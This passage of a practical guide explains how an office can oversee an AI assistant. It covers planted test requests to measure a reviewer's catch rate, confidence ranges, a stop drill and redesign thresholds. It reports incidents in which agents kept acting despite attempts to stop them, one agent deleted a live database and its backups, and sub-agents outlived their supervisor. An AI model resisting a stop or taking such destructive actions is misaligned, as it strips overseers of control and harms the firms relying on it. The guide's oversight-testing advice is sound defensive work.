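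She loses little by delaying, since a stranger can usually wait a few hours. If she does nothing, the stranger gets neither a reply nor a document. A sales office that depends on new contacts might let the assistant read strangers' messages through an isolated model and draft replies, but the office should keep the rule about documents.

She should read the shared to-do list, copy it into the assistant's folder and mark the tasks she has the authority to assign. The assistant can file papers or tidy her notes immediately, as long as she can undo the changes. It should prepare the price list message to clients as a draft, because only she knows whether the prices are final. It should get her approval before canceling the cleaning contract, and the request should show who wrote that entry.

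She could approve the whole list with one decision, but a list that ranges from renaming a folder to ending a contract needs more than one. Approving everything at once makes more sense if the list has ten harmless entries of her own.

### Testing with harmless requests

She needs tests to measure her own catch rate, which is the one that matters. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the approval queue and measuring whether reviewers catch them. She can do this safely by changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

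An office version could show a request to send the staff contact list to an unfamiliar address. The software would discard the request whatever she answered, and would tell her straight away if she had approved it. The tests need four precautions:

- She agrees to the tests in advance but doesn't know when they will come.
- Her deputy chooses the requests, and the assistant has no control over them.
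- Every test has a clear answer. In Turan's study, three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous.
- Some tests are legitimate requests that she ought to approve, since otherwise she could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Many products have no way to add test requests. In that case, her deputy can use a separate test account with dummy files and email it from an outside address to ask for one of them. This tests the whole arrangement, including whether the assistant proposes sending the file at all.

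If a model also reviews actions, the most useful result is the share of tests that both the model and the person miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure this, along with the total time from an agent's action to its correction. For the office manager, that time has to be shorter than the undo window or the wait until the next payment run.

For each test, she should record whether she caught it, how many requests she had already answered that day and how long she took. After a miss, she should work out what went wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of people overseeing a coding agent, some participants produced evidence that could have revealed a defect but still didn't fix it. If a reviewer never looked at the address, she needs a better screen. If she saw it and approved anyway, she may need a rule that takes the decision away from her.

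Test results can change with repetition. In the same study, participants resolved 27.8 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second. Two tests a month would also raise the share of harmful-looking requests among her 1,500 a year from about 0.1 percent to 1.7 percent. The increase probably helps her stay alert, so the rate measured during testing may not last if the tests stop.

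*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting known errors and responding to a missed one with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. It warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work toward the measure instead of the goal. The firm should therefore keep the results out of performance reviews.

### How little a few tests can show

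Suppose she catches three-quarters of the harmful tests. The range of true catch rates that fits this result depends on how many tests she has done.

| Tests | Caught | Plausible range for her true catch rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 47–91% |
| 24 | 18 | 55–88% |
| 48 | 36 | 61–85% |
| 100 | 75 | 66–82% |

Two tests a month give her 24 in a year, which is enough to tell a good reviewer from a very poor one but little more. Splitting them by session length leaves even fewer in each group. If she caught ten of twelve early in the day and seven of twelve late, it would look like fatigue, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

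Test results are even less useful for rare, serious harm. Suppose two harmful requests reach her each year and she is willing to approve one every five years. She would then have to catch 90 percent of them. Even if she caught all 24 in a test, her true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent, and she would need 35 tests without a miss to raise that lower limit above 90 percent. A small firm can't easily prove that its reviewer is good enough to guard bank details, which is another reason to remove the permission instead.

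Several firms using the same product could combine their results, or the vendor could do it for them. That would show how well the approval screen works on average, though not how well this office manager uses it.

### A drill for stopping the agent

Test requests don't show whether she can stop an assistant that is already acting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 695 reported AI incidents. In 42, people recognized a problem but failed to regain control. One of these was Summer Yue's, and in another, a telecommunications company's software kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to intervene. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

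These incidents reached public databases because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often stopping fails. However, they show that a stop button is not enough for fast actions. Software should also limit the rate, for example by pausing to ask after at most 20 deletions.

The drill takes about a quarter of an hour:

1. Fill a test mailbox with dummy messages and give the assistant a long, harmless job, such as moving 500 of them into folders.
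2. Start with only a phone, away from the office computer.
3. Stop the assistant without using its chat, by pausing it in the app's controls or revoking its access in the email account's security settings.
4. Count the messages it moves after the stop.
5. Check for anything still waiting, such as scheduled tasks, delayed emails and other agents it has started.

The third step rules out the chat because Yue's orders there didn't work. In the screenshots Willison (2026) described, Yue used one message to ask the agent what it was doing. That is a natural reaction, but the question should come after the agent has been stopped.

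The fifth step, which is easy to forget, is to plan how to stop agents that were started by other agents. Reid and colleagues warn that these may keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. They recommend passing the stop on to all of them and giving each a time limit.

Her deputy should also do the drill, since the assistant may go wrong while she is on holiday. They should agree beforehand on what would make them stop it, because people often have a way to stop and don't use it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), pilots must abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end that way. A simple rule would be to stop the assistant first whenever it does something neither of them can explain.

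### When to change the design

Thresholds are easier to follow if the firm sets them before it sees any results. These suggested starting points are untested, and a firm with more at stake should be stricter.

| Measure | Change the design if | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests involving money or staff data | She misses one | Remove the permission, or require a second reviewer |
| Catch rate on other harmful tests | She catches fewer than 18 of 24 | Forbid the actions she missed, or improve what the screen shows |
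| Refusals of legitimate tests | She refuses more than 3 of 24 | Show more context, or narrow what needs approval |
| Catch rate by position in the queue | The late rate stays at least 20 points lower over 48 tests | Lower the daily limit and move reviews to the morning |
| Time per decision | The median halves while the approval rate stays the same | Change the reviewer for a while and check some recent approvals |
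| Requests at the gate | More than 10 a day for a week | Slow the assistant down and find out which action is responsible |
| Approval requests that expire unopened | More than 1 in 20 | Name a deputy or extend the time limit |
| Veto windows that end unopened | Any | Turn that kind of action into drafts |
| Stop drill | Any action starts more than 30 seconds after the stop | End unattended work until the vendor or administrator fixes it |

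A shorter review time may only mean that she has become more skilled or that the requests have become simpler. A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 percent approved more over time and 35 percent approved less. The paper recommends having someone recheck part of any long run of approvals. In this office, her deputy could reread ten approved messages a month to check whether she should have approved them.

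One missed test involving bank details is enough reason to change the design. She can expect so few real cases that getting a reliable average could take years, and removing one permission adds only a few minutes of typing for the firm.

The firm should repeat the stop drill and several tests whenever the vendor changes the model, the default mode or the permission settings. Results from the old setup are weak evidence that the new one still requests approval before sending anything.
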